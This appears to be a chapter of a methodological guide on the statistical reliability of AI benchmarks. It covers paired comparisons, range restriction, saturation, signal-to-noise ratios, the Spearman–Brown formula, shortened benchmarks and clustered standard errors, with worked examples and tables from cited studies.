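Without pairing, the variance would be twice as large. The rule is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' right and wrong answers. The variance of a paired difference is on average twice the squared SEM, so the rule implies that for models of similar accuracy the SEM should be about 1/√2, or 71%, of the standard error that laboratories report.

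The rule shows why overlapping error bars are a poor test of whether two models differ. The 95% bars of two models with equal standard errors overlap until their scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, but in a paired comparison a difference of about two standard errors is significant.

Wang's explanation assumes that two similar models have the same chance of success, u, on each question, and that u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across questions. This distribution is U-shaped, so most questions are either very easy or very hard for these models. Each model's prediction noise, the average of u(1 − u), is then p(1 − p) / 2. Data noise cancels in the difference between the two models' scores because they share the same u, and their prediction noise adds up to p(1 − p).

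This explanation must be incomplete. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2. The total noise was similar at both temperatures, although under the theory all of it would be prediction noise.

The rule fails when models mostly guess, as weak models do on MMLU. Two models that guess independently get the same questions right only by chance, so pairing them doesn't help.

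For HumanEval, with its 164 programming problems, Wang gives these approximate figures for models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaging many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaging many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

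Averaging helps so much in the last row because prediction noise is usually larger than data noise once models are paired. On MATH500, where each model answered each of 500 mathematics problems around 1,000 times, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. Averaging many answers would therefore reduce the total standard error by more than half.

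The effect was even stronger on SWE-bench Verified, where Wang compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. The standard error from data noise was about one sixth of that from prediction noise. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is not quite significant. Averaging over five successive stages of training raised it to 3.5. Closely related models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so averaging is likely to help less when comparing unrelated models.

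Keeping the results for individual questions allows a much more precise estimate of prediction noise than using only the standard deviation of total scores across several runs. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of success. Estimates of the noise variance from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the variation within each question. The typical error in the estimated standard deviation is about 35% using the totals and 2% using the individual questions. But the question-level method assumes that chance acts separately on each question. If a server fault lowers all the scores in one run, only the totals will show the full effect.

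Applying Wang's rule can change which published differences count as significant. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, tested whether nine models in a table from the Llama 3 report differed on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Only total scores were available, so the analysis was unpaired. After correcting for 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. One was the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has an unpaired standard error of 0.37 points. If the rule holds for these models, the paired standard error is about 0.26 points, and the gap is about three standard errors. By the same calculation, all three gaps would probably be significant even after the correction.

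A statistically significant difference may still not matter in practice, especially when averaging makes tiny differences detectable. If one model has a 60% chance on each of 100 true-or-false questions and another has 61%, enough repetitions will show that the second is better. But Wang points out that both would score 100% if each took a majority vote over many of its answers. Averages can even favour the wrong model. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never the rest, while another has a 10% chance on every problem. The first has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but if a program can check the solutions, as with formal proofs, the second will solve every problem given enough attempts, while the first will remain at 50%.

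## Why does one benchmark have different reliabilities for different groups of models?

Reliability is lower when the models in a group are more similar in ability, because true differences then make up less of the score variance, even if the benchmark and its errors stay the same. This matters because people mostly want to compare the leading models, while reliability studies often include much weaker ones.

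### Range restriction

Psychometricians call this effect range restriction. Suppose a benchmark has a reliability of 0.98 in a varied group of models whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The SEM is 15 × √0.02, or 2.1 points, and the error variance is 4.5. If another group has the same error variance, then

new reliability = 1 − old error variance / new score variance

For a group of leading models with a standard deviation of 3 points, the reliability is 1 − 4.5/9 = 0.50. The next table shows other groups. Its last column is arcsin(√(1 − reliability)) / π, which assumes that true scores and errors are normally distributed.

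| Standard deviation of scores | Reliability | Chance of ranking two random models wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.98 | 5% |
| 9 | 0.94 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 25% |

Adding much weaker models to a group can raise the reliability. Suppose ten leading models average 85% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and an analyst adds two old models that both score 45%. The standard deviation of all twelve scores is 15.2 points, so the reliability rises from 0.50 to 0.98, even though the benchmark is no better at ranking the ten leading models.

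The formula requires that models be selected for reasons unrelated to their measurement errors, such as their release date or their results on another benchmark. If an analyst selects the ten highest scorers from a single run, luck will have raised more of their scores than it lowered, and their average will tend to fall on a retest. The analyst can avoid this by selecting the models with one set of questions and calculating reliability on another.

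Groups of leading models are also small, so estimates of their standard deviation are imprecise. With five models, an observed standard deviation of 3 points is compatible with a true value from 1.8 to 8.6 points, and so with a reliability from zero to 0.94. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports similar uncertainty in a measure of how well benchmarks separate models. On AIME 2024, a small set of competition mathematics problems, the measure had a 95% interval of 0.54 to 1.19 because its value depends on which models are in the sample.

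The effect also appears in real benchmarks. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that differences between ten frontier models made up only 1.9% to 4.2% of score variance on three of four question sets.

### When does the SEM carry over to another group?

The SEM does not depend on true-score variance, so narrowing the group does not in itself change it. The British MRCP examination for physicians narrows its group by letting candidates take the Part 2 written paper only after passing Part 1, which removes the weakest candidates. *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality* concludes that the SEM is a better measure of such an examination's quality than its reliability is.

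But the SEM can change if the new group scores at a different level. Suppose the SEM is 2.1 points at a score of 60%. Error variance at a score of p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), so at 95% the SEM would be about 2.1 × √(0.0475 / 0.24), or 0.9 points. If the leading models average 95% with a standard deviation of 3 points, their reliability is then 0.90 instead of 0.50. However, scores so close to the maximum usually have a smaller spread. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the reliability would be only 0.11.

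The SEM for relative error also depends on how similar the models are. Related models share strengths that cancel when they are compared, so an SEM from a mixed group will often be too large for close relatives. It is safest to estimate the SEM from the models being compared. This is easier than estimating their reliability, because a few models are enough to estimate the error precisely but not the spread of true scores.

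### The same effect in tests of judges

Range restriction also affects studies of language-model judges, but there the group usually consists of answers rather than models. Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* treats each graded answer as a test-taker.

Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each contained a random selection of the ten claims on a checklist, so Zhu knew the correct verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which claims were present, and its output was usable for 180 answers. It was wrong in 4.72% of its verdicts, nearly always because it marked a missing claim as present.

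KR-20 is nearly the same for the judge's verdicts (0.5223) and the correct ones (0.5231), partly by coincidence. If the judge had made errors at the same rates but independently of each other, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. Its errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which increased the variance of the totals and raised KR-20.

In a simulation, Zhu kept the judge's error rate fixed and varied how much the answers differed. Let s be the width of the range from which each answer's expected share of claims comes. The range is centred on one half, so these shares have variance s²/12. A judge that errs with probability e on each verdict reports a claim with probability e + (1 − 2e) × share, which multiplies the variance by (1 − 2e)². Each verdict has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer is

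r = (s² / 3) × (1 − 2e)²

For s = 0.8 and e = 0.0472, r is 0.175. Putting this into the earlier formula for alpha, with ten criteria, gives 0.68. Zhu's simulated averages agree closely with this calculation:

| Expected share of claims in each answer | KR-20, no errors | KR-20, 4.72% errors | KR-20, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.111 | 0.098 | 0.068 |
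| 30% to 70% | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.174 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.325 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.457 |

At the same judge error rate, the reliability coefficient ranges from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on the answers being judged. Verdicts from a judge that is wrong one time in five have a KR-20 of 0.457 on the most varied answers, while a perfect judge's verdicts have a KR-20 of only 0.366 on answers in the 30% to 70% range. Zhu recommends reporting the judge's error rates and each coefficient's value for the correct verdicts.

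### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to its maximum that it can no longer separate them. Suppose the leading models always answer the same 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. For them, the benchmark is effectively a 50-question test. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each of these 50 correctly and another has a 40% chance, their expected scores are 98% and 97%. The standard error of the difference between runs is about 0.5 points, so this large gap on the hard questions is only two standard errors. Weaker models still differ on the other 950 questions, so alpha for the full range of models can remain very high.

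Conditional reliability describes how well a test separates models at a particular level of ability. It comes from item response theory, which models the chance of a correct answer as a function of ability and difficulty. In the simplest version,

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A small increase in ability raises P at a rate of P(1 − P). The standard error of a score on n equally hard questions is √[P(1 − P) / n]. Dividing this by the rate converts it into units of ability:

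error in ability = 1 / √[n × P(1 − P)]

The next table applies this to 100 equally hard questions. The last two columns show reliability, which is the variance of true ability divided by the sum of that variance and the squared error.

| Expected score | Error in points | Error in ability | Reliability if abilities have SD 1 | Reliability if abilities have SD 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
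| 88% | 3.2 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 98% | 1.3 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

As scores approach 100%, the error in points shrinks, but the differences between models shrink faster. Each column shows the effect of saturation, and comparing the last two columns shows the effect of range restriction. Both usually affect leading models. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook uses a slightly different formula, which subtracts the ratio of squared error to ability variance from 1. The results are similar when the error is small, but for a score of 98% and an SD of 1 the textbook's formula gives 0.43 instead of 0.64, and at higher scores it becomes negative. To avoid low reliability, the textbook recommends choosing questions whose difficulty matches the ability of the models of interest.

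In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation on the leaderboards of 60 language benchmarks. They divided the score gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error to get a ratio R, and defined a saturation index as exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. The index was at least 0.7, which they call high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

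The count of 29 depends heavily on an unusual standard error, which uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. If the first model scores 92% and the fifth 88% on a benchmark with 1,000 questions, the ordinary standard error of the gap is 1.3 points and the index is practically zero. With the study's default, the standard error is 7.5 points and the index is 0.75, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, but the ranking of benchmarks changed little. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count. Benchmarks with more questions also appear less saturated partly because of how the index is defined, since more questions make the standard error smaller.

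Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models are tied well below the maximum. A stagnant benchmark may separate models again when a new kind of model appears. But the tie may also come from flawed questions. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject working solutions.

Even when every leading model solves a problem, the solutions may differ in quality. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used only correct solutions to questions that the three best earlier models had all solved. A language model compared these solutions in pairs, and the paper used the comparisons to predict newer models' ability on harder questions. For 16 models, the average squared error was 0.26, less than a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model has the average ability of the earlier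 models.

That assumption is easy to improve on, because new models are usually better than the average earlier one. But the method did no better in four of ten half-year tests in mathematics and science, and it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. The method also measures something other than accuracy. Two models that always solve a problem have the same true score for accuracy on it, even if one model's solutions are more elegant.

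### The signal-to-noise ratio

AI developers often try out ideas on small models before training a large one. For example, they may train a small model on each of several datasets and use the best dataset for the large model. This works only if the benchmark can separate the small models. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a ratio for choosing suitable benchmarks:

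signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of a model's scores late in training / average of those scores

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

The signal comes from the final scores of models trained with similar amounts of compute. The noise comes from the scores of a model's last few checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. This noise closely tracks the variation between training runs with different random seeds or data orders, which takes much more compute to measure.

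The study covered 30 benchmarks and 465 models (375 according to its abstract). In one experiment, Heineman and colleagues compared 25 training datasets. For each pair, they checked whether the dataset that was better for small models was also better for models with about a billion parameters. The ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the two model sizes gave the same result, but neither signal nor noise alone predicted this.

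The ratio is closely related to reliability, but it uses the range of scores instead of their variance. With 25 equally good models, chance alone would typically produce a range of 3.9 times the noise. If scores follow a bell curve, a ratio of 10 for 25 models corresponds to a reliability of about 1 − (3.9/10)², or 0.85. This is closer to retest reliability than to alpha, because the noise does not include variation from the choice of questions.

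Benchmarks that are too hard have the same problem as saturated ones. For models with a billion parameters, the ratio was 1.2 on GSM8K and 1.9 on a set of harder mathematics problems. Smaller models' scores predicted which dataset was better 46% and 51% of the time, which is about chance. Heineman and colleagues then replaced accuracy with bits per byte, which is based on the probability that a model assigns to the text of the correct answer. The ratios rose to 7.0 and 88.6, and the predictions were right 77% and 90% of the time. A model can assign a higher probability to a correct answer before it can produce that answer, so bits per byte detects progress that accuracy misses.

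Using fewer questions sometimes helped too. Sixteen of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher ratio than the whole benchmark. That is expected, because the researchers picked the subjects with the highest ratios, but the selection also improved predictions by 2.6 percentage points. They suggest that low ratios may indicate poor questions. Of 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions had errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected there by chance, so this is weak evidence.

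### Are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 useful grades?

Many researchers judge reliability by fixed thresholds. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) classifies values below 0.50 as unacceptable, and values of at least 0.70 as acceptable, 0.80 as good and 0.90 as excellent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compares its alphas of 0.930 to 0.974 with a conventional minimum of 0.70. Other researchers use a threshold of 0.80 or aim for 0.90.

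Range restriction makes such grades misleading for benchmarks. The benchmark with an SEM of 2.1 points would be graded excellent for the varied group and barely above unacceptable for the leading models. A higher grade also doesn't imply a smaller error. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook gives the example of a benchmark with a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. Its SEM is 1.6 points, smaller than the 2.1 points of the benchmark with a reliability of 0.98.

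Reliability thresholds make more sense for school examinations than for AI benchmarks, because next year's pupils will probably resemble this year's. The population of language models changes much faster, and developers deliberately make each generation better. A coefficient calculated from last year's models may therefore greatly overstate the benchmark's reliability for this year's best models. Small samples also make the coefficient imprecise. With only ten models, the confidence interval around an alpha of 0.70 extends from unacceptable to excellent.

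Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply the 0.70 threshold to judges. They gave seven judge models four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They then estimated the quality of each graded item and calculated

marginal reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average error variance)

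They write that a judge with a low value "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". But, as Zhu points out, the value also depends on how much the graded items differ. If all the summaries in a collection were about equally good, even an excellent judge could fall below 0.70. Comparing several judges on the same items is fairer because the spread of true quality is the same for all of them. Correlated errors can still inflate one judge's value, though.

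Even a very precise test can have a low reliability coefficient. Suppose the leading models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points and the SEM is 0.5 points. The reliability is only 0.31, but the scores show that these models perform almost equally well on the test's questions. Someone choosing between them may need to know only that, and can then decide based on price or speed.

A reliability threshold is still a useful planning target once a developer has specified the group of models and the purpose of the test. For comparing individual models, it is more direct to start from the smallest difference that matters. Two scores differ significantly if the gap between them exceeds about 1.96 × √2 × SEM, which is about 5.9 points when the SEM is 2.1 points. A developer who wants a 2-point gap to be significant needs an SEM of about 0.7 points, whatever the reliability.

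## How much reliability do extra questions add?

A longer benchmark is more reliable because errors on different questions partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much reliability changes when a developer adds or removes questions.

### The Spearman–Brown formula

Suppose a test has reliability r, and a developer adds parallel forms until it is k times as long. Each form gives a model the same true score T, so the total contains k × T, which has a variance of k² × Var(T). The errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to only k × Var(E). Hence

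reliability of the longer test = k² × Var(T) / [k² × Var(T) + k × Var(E)]

Dividing the top and bottom by k × Var(X) gives the usual form, of which the split-half correction is the case k = 2:

reliability of the longer test = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Making a test k times as long multiplies its ratio of true variance to error variance by k. This ratio is r / (1 − r), where r is the reliability. If a 50-question test has a reliability of 0.80, its ratio is 4. With 100 questions, the ratio is 8 and the reliability is 0.89. With 200, the ratio is 16 and the reliability is 0.94.

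In an example from the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook, a single response has a reliability of about 0.09. The ratio of true-score variance to error variance is then 0.099, so 100 questions raise the ratio to 9.9 and the reliability to 0.91. Both reliabilities are for absolute error, but the formula also works for relative error, since averaging over n questions divides either error variance by n.

To find the length that a target requires, divide the target ratio by the current one:

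k = [target / (1 − target)] × [(1 − r) / r]

The table of six models and five questions had a KR-20 of 0.50, which means the ratio of true-score variance to error variance was 1. A reliability of 0.90 requires a ratio of 9, so if the 0.50 were accurate, the test would have to be nine times as long, or 45 questions.

The same calculation works for raters. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests the visual creativity of language models, uses it to choose how many ratings each drawing needs for a reliability of at least 0.75. The target ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so each drawing needs 3 × (1 − r) / r ratings, rounded up, where r is the reliability of a single rating. In a collection of human ratings that the study cites, r was 0.39 for creativity, so five ratings would reach the target and eight would reach 0.84. As with questions, the calculation assumes that raters' errors are uncorrelated.

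### Why the error keeps shrinking after reliability levels off

Suppose the true scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the SEM on 50 questions is 5 points. The reliability is then 100/125, or 0.80. Longer versions of the benchmark would give these figures:

| Questions | Reliability | SEM, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 3.5 |
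| 200 | 0.94 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 1.8 |
| 800 | 0.98 | 1.3 |

The coefficient rises less with each doubling because it cannot exceed 1. The SEM of the percentage score is proportional to 1/√n, so every doubling reduces it by 29%. (Counted in questions instead of percentage points, the SEM grows, from 2.5 questions on the shortest version to 10 on the longest.)

A developer who aims for a reliability of 0.90 could stop at 113 questions. The SEM would be 3.3 points, and two models would have to differ by about 9 points for the gap to be significant. Making a 2-point gap significant takes about 2,400 questions, which raises the reliability to 0.995. The coefficient alone understates the value of the extra questions, because it rises by less than 0.1 while the smallest significant gap falls from about 9 points to 2.

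The number of questions needed for a given reliability also depends on which models are compared. If the true scores of the leading models have a standard deviation of only 3 points and the errors are unchanged, a 50-question test has a reliability of 0.26, and reaching 0.90 takes 1,250 questions instead of 113.

### Do the added questions have to be parallel?

The derivation assumes that the new questions are parallel to the old ones, which is never fully true of real questions. A constant difference in difficulty doesn't matter, but questions also differ in how much noise they contain and in what they measure.

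Ellis (2023), in *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms*, proved that random selection can replace this assumption if the test is long. The questions must come at random from a very large pool. Their errors must be independent once we fix whatever determines the true scores, such as a set of abilities, and the true scores must be bounded, as they always are for right-or-wrong questions. Take the reliability of a random test of n questions and use the formula backwards to convert it to the reliability of one question. As n grows, the result settles at

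Var(T∞) / [Var(T∞) + average error variance of a question]

where T∞ is the test-taker's average true score over the whole pool. Once this value has settled, the formula correctly relates the reliabilities of tests of different lengths. The questions may measure any number of different abilities.

Ellis gives an example in which a developer draws questions at random from a pool. The pool contains three kinds of question, with error variances of 3, 6 and 9, and the true-score variance is 1, so single questions have reliabilities of 0.25, 0.14 and 0.10. A test of three questions can have a reliability anywhere from 0.25 to 0.50, depending on which kinds the developer draws. The median is 0.33, which the formula predicts from the median of 0.14 for single questions, but the reliability of a particular test can be far from that prediction.

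The formula is also less accurate when short tests measure several abilities. Ellis simulated pools of 1,000 questions and drew random tests of up to 50 questions from them. When all questions measured one ability, the formula predicted the average reliability at other lengths with an error of at most 0.02. With five unrelated abilities, the largest errors were between 0.03 and 0.12, and predictions from short tests overestimated the reliability of longer ones.

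This happens because Ellis counts a test-taker's strengths on the chosen questions as part of the true score, as retest reliability does. Suppose Var(M) is 0.01, Var(MQ) is 0.05 and Var(R) is 0.14. With ten questions, the true-score variance is 0.01 + 0.05/10 = 0.015, the error variance is 0.014, and the reliability is 0.52. The formula predicts 0.91 for 100 questions. The correct value is 0.88, because the interactions also average out as the test grows, which lowers the true-score variance to 0.0105.

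The relative coefficient for generalized accuracy, which alpha estimates, doesn't have this problem because it counts the interactions as error. In the same example, it is 0.34 for ten questions and 0.84 for 100, as the formula predicts. Alpha is therefore a safer starting point than the correlation between two runs when planning a longer benchmark.

Developers who write new questions can't assume that the questions are parallel or randomly selected. In *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?*, Lee (2026) calculated the reliability of 889 sets of test and questionnaire data from people. Doubling the number of questions was associated with a fall in unreliability (one minus the reliability) to between 0.77 and 0.79 of its previous value. For a test with a reliability of 0.80, the formula predicts that doubling would multiply unreliability by 0.56, raising reliability to 0.89, but Lee's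 pattern suggests a rise to only about 0.84.

Lee attributes the shortfall to the more varied content of real added questions. However, the analysis compares different tests instead of lengthening one, so it doesn't contradict the formula. Developers of short questionnaires may choose closely similar questions because they have room for only a few. Lee's figures are a reason to pilot the new questions before relying on a prediction, but they don't measure how much reliability a developer would gain by adding more questions of the same kind.

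### What happens when a benchmark is shortened?

Running every question can be expensive, so evaluators often want to use fewer. The formula also covers this case, with k below 1. If a benchmark of 1,000 questions has a reliability of 0.98, its ratio is 49. A random tenth of the questions has a ratio of 4.9 and a reliability of 0.83, and a random 50 questions have a reliability of 0.71. A reliability of 0.90 requires 184 questions. An evaluator with the full table of results can check these predictions by drawing random subsets from it, but can't check predictions about adding new questions until someone has written them.

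Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, estimated models' scores on full benchmarks from small subsets of the questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. Random subsets of 50, 100 and 200 questions gave average errors of 4.8, 3.3 and 2.1 percentage points.

Ellis points out that the Spearman–Brown formula holds in generalizability theory exactly when the error variance is inversely proportional to the number of questions. Under this rule, the standard error of 4.8 points should fall to 3.4 and 2.4 points for the longer subsets. The observed errors are a little smaller because the target is the score on a finite benchmark, and a subset that contains every question has no error at all. Multiplying the standard error by √(1 − n/N), where N is here the size of the full benchmark, corrects for this. For a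 benchmark of 1,000 questions, the predictions become 3.3 and 2.2 points, very close to what Zhang and colleagues found.

This supports the part of the formula that concerns error, though not the prediction for rankings directly, since these errors are absolute.

### Why a few good questions can beat many poor ones

The formula treats all questions as equally useful, but some measure a model's ability much better than others. The four questions in the example of coefficient omega have loadings of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The best question alone has a reliability of 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Adding the second raises omega to 0.66, but adding the third lowers it to 0.64, and the fourth lowers it to 0.59. The weak questions contribute almost as much variance to the total as the strong ones, but most of it is noise. An analyst can avoid the loss by giving weaker questions less weight. The best weights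 raise the reliability to 0.72, although the score is then no longer a percentage of correct answers.

In the simplest version of item response theory, the error in a model's estimated ability shrinks as the sum of P(1 − P) over the questions grows, where P is the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Each question's share of that sum is called its information. A question that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides 0.25 units, about as much as 25 questions on which its chance is 99%. A benchmark with 100 questions at 50% therefore measures the model's ability more precisely than one with 1,000 questions at 98%.

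Questions also differ in discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−[a × (ability − difficulty)])

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the information of such a question as a² × P(1 − P). When the difficulty matches the model's ability, a question with a discrimination of 2 is thus worth four with a discrimination of 1. But its advantage disappears as models improve:

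| Ability minus difficulty | Information if a = 1 | Information if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A question whose success rate rises steeply with model ability separates models sharply near its own difficulty, but models only a little stronger almost always answer it correctly. A short benchmark made of the questions that best separate this year's models can therefore saturate sooner than one made of randomly chosen questions.

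### Do the selected questions work for new models?

*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) made short benchmarks popular. It used earlier models' results to choose 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, and estimated a model's full MMLU score with an average error of under 2 points. Researchers have since tried many ways of selecting questions and estimating the full score from the results.

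Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods in two situations. In the first, the known models and the new ones were random samples from the same collection. In the second, the known models were the weakest half and the new ones the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error, in points, for four of the methods. Regression uses the known models to learn how results on the chosen questions relate to the full score. GP-IRT, from *tinyBenchmarks*, combines a selected subset with item response theory.

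| Method | Similar models: 50 / 100 / 200 questions | Stronger models: 50 / 100 / 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 / 3.3 / 2.1 | 4.6 / 3.1 / 2.0 |
| Random questions with regression | 2.9 / 2.1 / 1.5 | 13.6 / 12.1 / 11.1 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 / 2.1 / 1.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 / 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 / 2.3 / 1.8 | 4.0 / 2.8 / 2.0 |

For similar models, regression on 50 random questions was more accurate than the plain average of 100. Zhang and colleagues write that no method beats a random sample twice as large, but their own averages contradict this. Choosing questions carefully added little. Searching 10,000 random subsets for the best one reduced the error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points.

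For stronger models, regression was far less accurate than a plain average. Quadrupling the number of questions more than halved the error of the plain average but reduced the error of regression only from 13.6 to 11.1 points. Most of the regression error comes from applying a relationship learned on weak models to strong ones, rather than from chance, so the Spearman–Brown formula does not predict how fast it shrinks as questions are added. If the regression underestimated all strong models by the same amount, their ranking would still be correct, but their reported scores would be much too low.

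AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) was the only method that beat the plain average score on random questions overall in both situations. It predicts a new model's result on each question from the known models' results on that question, and uses the predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. Suppose a model gets 80% on 50 random questions from a benchmark of 1,000, and the predictions average 75% for those questions but 70% for the others. The sample was probably easy, so AIPW lowers the score by 0.95 × 5 points, to about 75%. If the predictions are useless, the correction tends to be small and the estimate stays close to the plain average. But AIPW's advantage for stronger models was modest and was gone by 200 questions.

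Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found larger gains from selecting questions. Their method picks questions one at a time, favoring those whose results are most informative about the total score and overlap least with the questions already chosen. It mostly selects questions of medium difficulty. With results from 30 or 50 known models, it estimated scores and rankings on right-or-wrong benchmarks better than competing methods, including regression on random questions. With fewer known models, it was less able to identify the informative questions, and a subset that represented the whole benchmark gave smaller errors.

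The method was also generally the best when Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao tested it on model families it had not seen, though by a smaller margin. But when they used the strongest 30% of models as the new ones, AIPW did best. They warn against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the known ones, since such a model may pass or fail every selected question. Selected subsets are therefore better suited to following a model through training, where each version resembles earlier ones, than to measuring a new model stronger than the known ones.

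Another reason for caution is that luck in selecting questions may have inflated omega for the 60-question short forms. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used the results of 102 models to estimate the discrimination of questions in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. When the models were split at random into two halves, the rank correlation between the two sets of estimates averaged 0.61 and varied from 0.42 to 0.75, which the paper describes as strong agreement. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to models instead of questions gives a reliability of roughly 0.76 for estimates from all 102 models. Reaching 0.90 would take about 290 models. An evaluator who keeps only the questions with the highest estimates will therefore include some whose estimates are high by chance.

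*Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) selects questions using only their text, so it needs no results from earlier models. This avoids fitting the selection to those models, but the text alone doesn't show directly which questions separate strong models from weak ones.

Adaptive testing instead chooses questions for each model as the test proceeds. The software estimates the model's ability, asks the most informative remaining question, updates the estimate, and repeats until the error is small enough. A strong new model quickly gets harder questions. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook cites work in which 50 adaptively chosen questions per benchmark led to decisions roughly as accurate as those from the full evaluation. But someone still has to estimate each question's difficulty from a pilot group of models, and errors in those estimates no longer cancel when two models answer different questions.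 Adaptive testing also cannot help if even the hardest questions in the pool are too easy.

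## What happens when questions share a passage or a source?

Questions that share a passage or a source tend to share errors, so averaging over them removes less error than averaging over unrelated questions. For example, a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. The usual standard error and coefficient alpha assume unrelated errors. When errors are shared, the standard error can be far too small and alpha far too high.

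### The variance of correlated errors

Suppose the errors on n questions all have variance s², and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their sum contains n × s² from the questions themselves and n(n − 1) × r × s² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average score:

error variance = (s² / n) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

The error variance is s²/n if r is zero, but if r is positive, it approaches r × s² rather than zero as n grows. For right-or-wrong questions with a 50% chance of success, s² is 0.25. With r = 0.02, the standard error is 8.6 points for 100 questions and 7.1 points for 10,000, and adding more questions hardly reduces it further. If the errors were independent, the standard errors would be 5.0 and 0.5 points.

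An error common to a whole test behaves like this. Passages usually produce a milder pattern, in which errors correlate within a cluster but not between clusters. If every cluster has m questions, each error correlates with only m − 1 others, so

error variance = (s² / n) × [1 + (m − 1) × r]

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective question count, the number of unrelated questions that would measure the model just as precisely.

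In a benchmark with 100 passages and ten questions on each, an r of 0.2 gives a design effect of 2.8, so the 1,000 questions have an effective count of 357. Writing 40 more questions about each passage raises the effective count only to 463. With 100 passages, it can't exceed 500, which is the number of passages divided by r. Doubling the number of passages instead, with ten questions on each, would raise it to 714.

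### Clustered standard errors

An analyst doesn't need to know r to allow for clusters. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. For each cluster, the analyst takes the number of correct answers and subtracts the number that the model's average score would predict. With these deviations,

clustered standard error = √(sum of squared deviations) / n

Suppose a model answers five questions on each of four passages and gets 5, 4, 4 and 1 right. Its score is 14 out of 20, or 70%, an average of 3.5 correct answers per passage. The deviations from that average are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −2.5, and their squares sum to 9. The square root of 9 is 3, so the clustered standard error is 3/20, or 15 percentage points, while the usual formula gives about 10.

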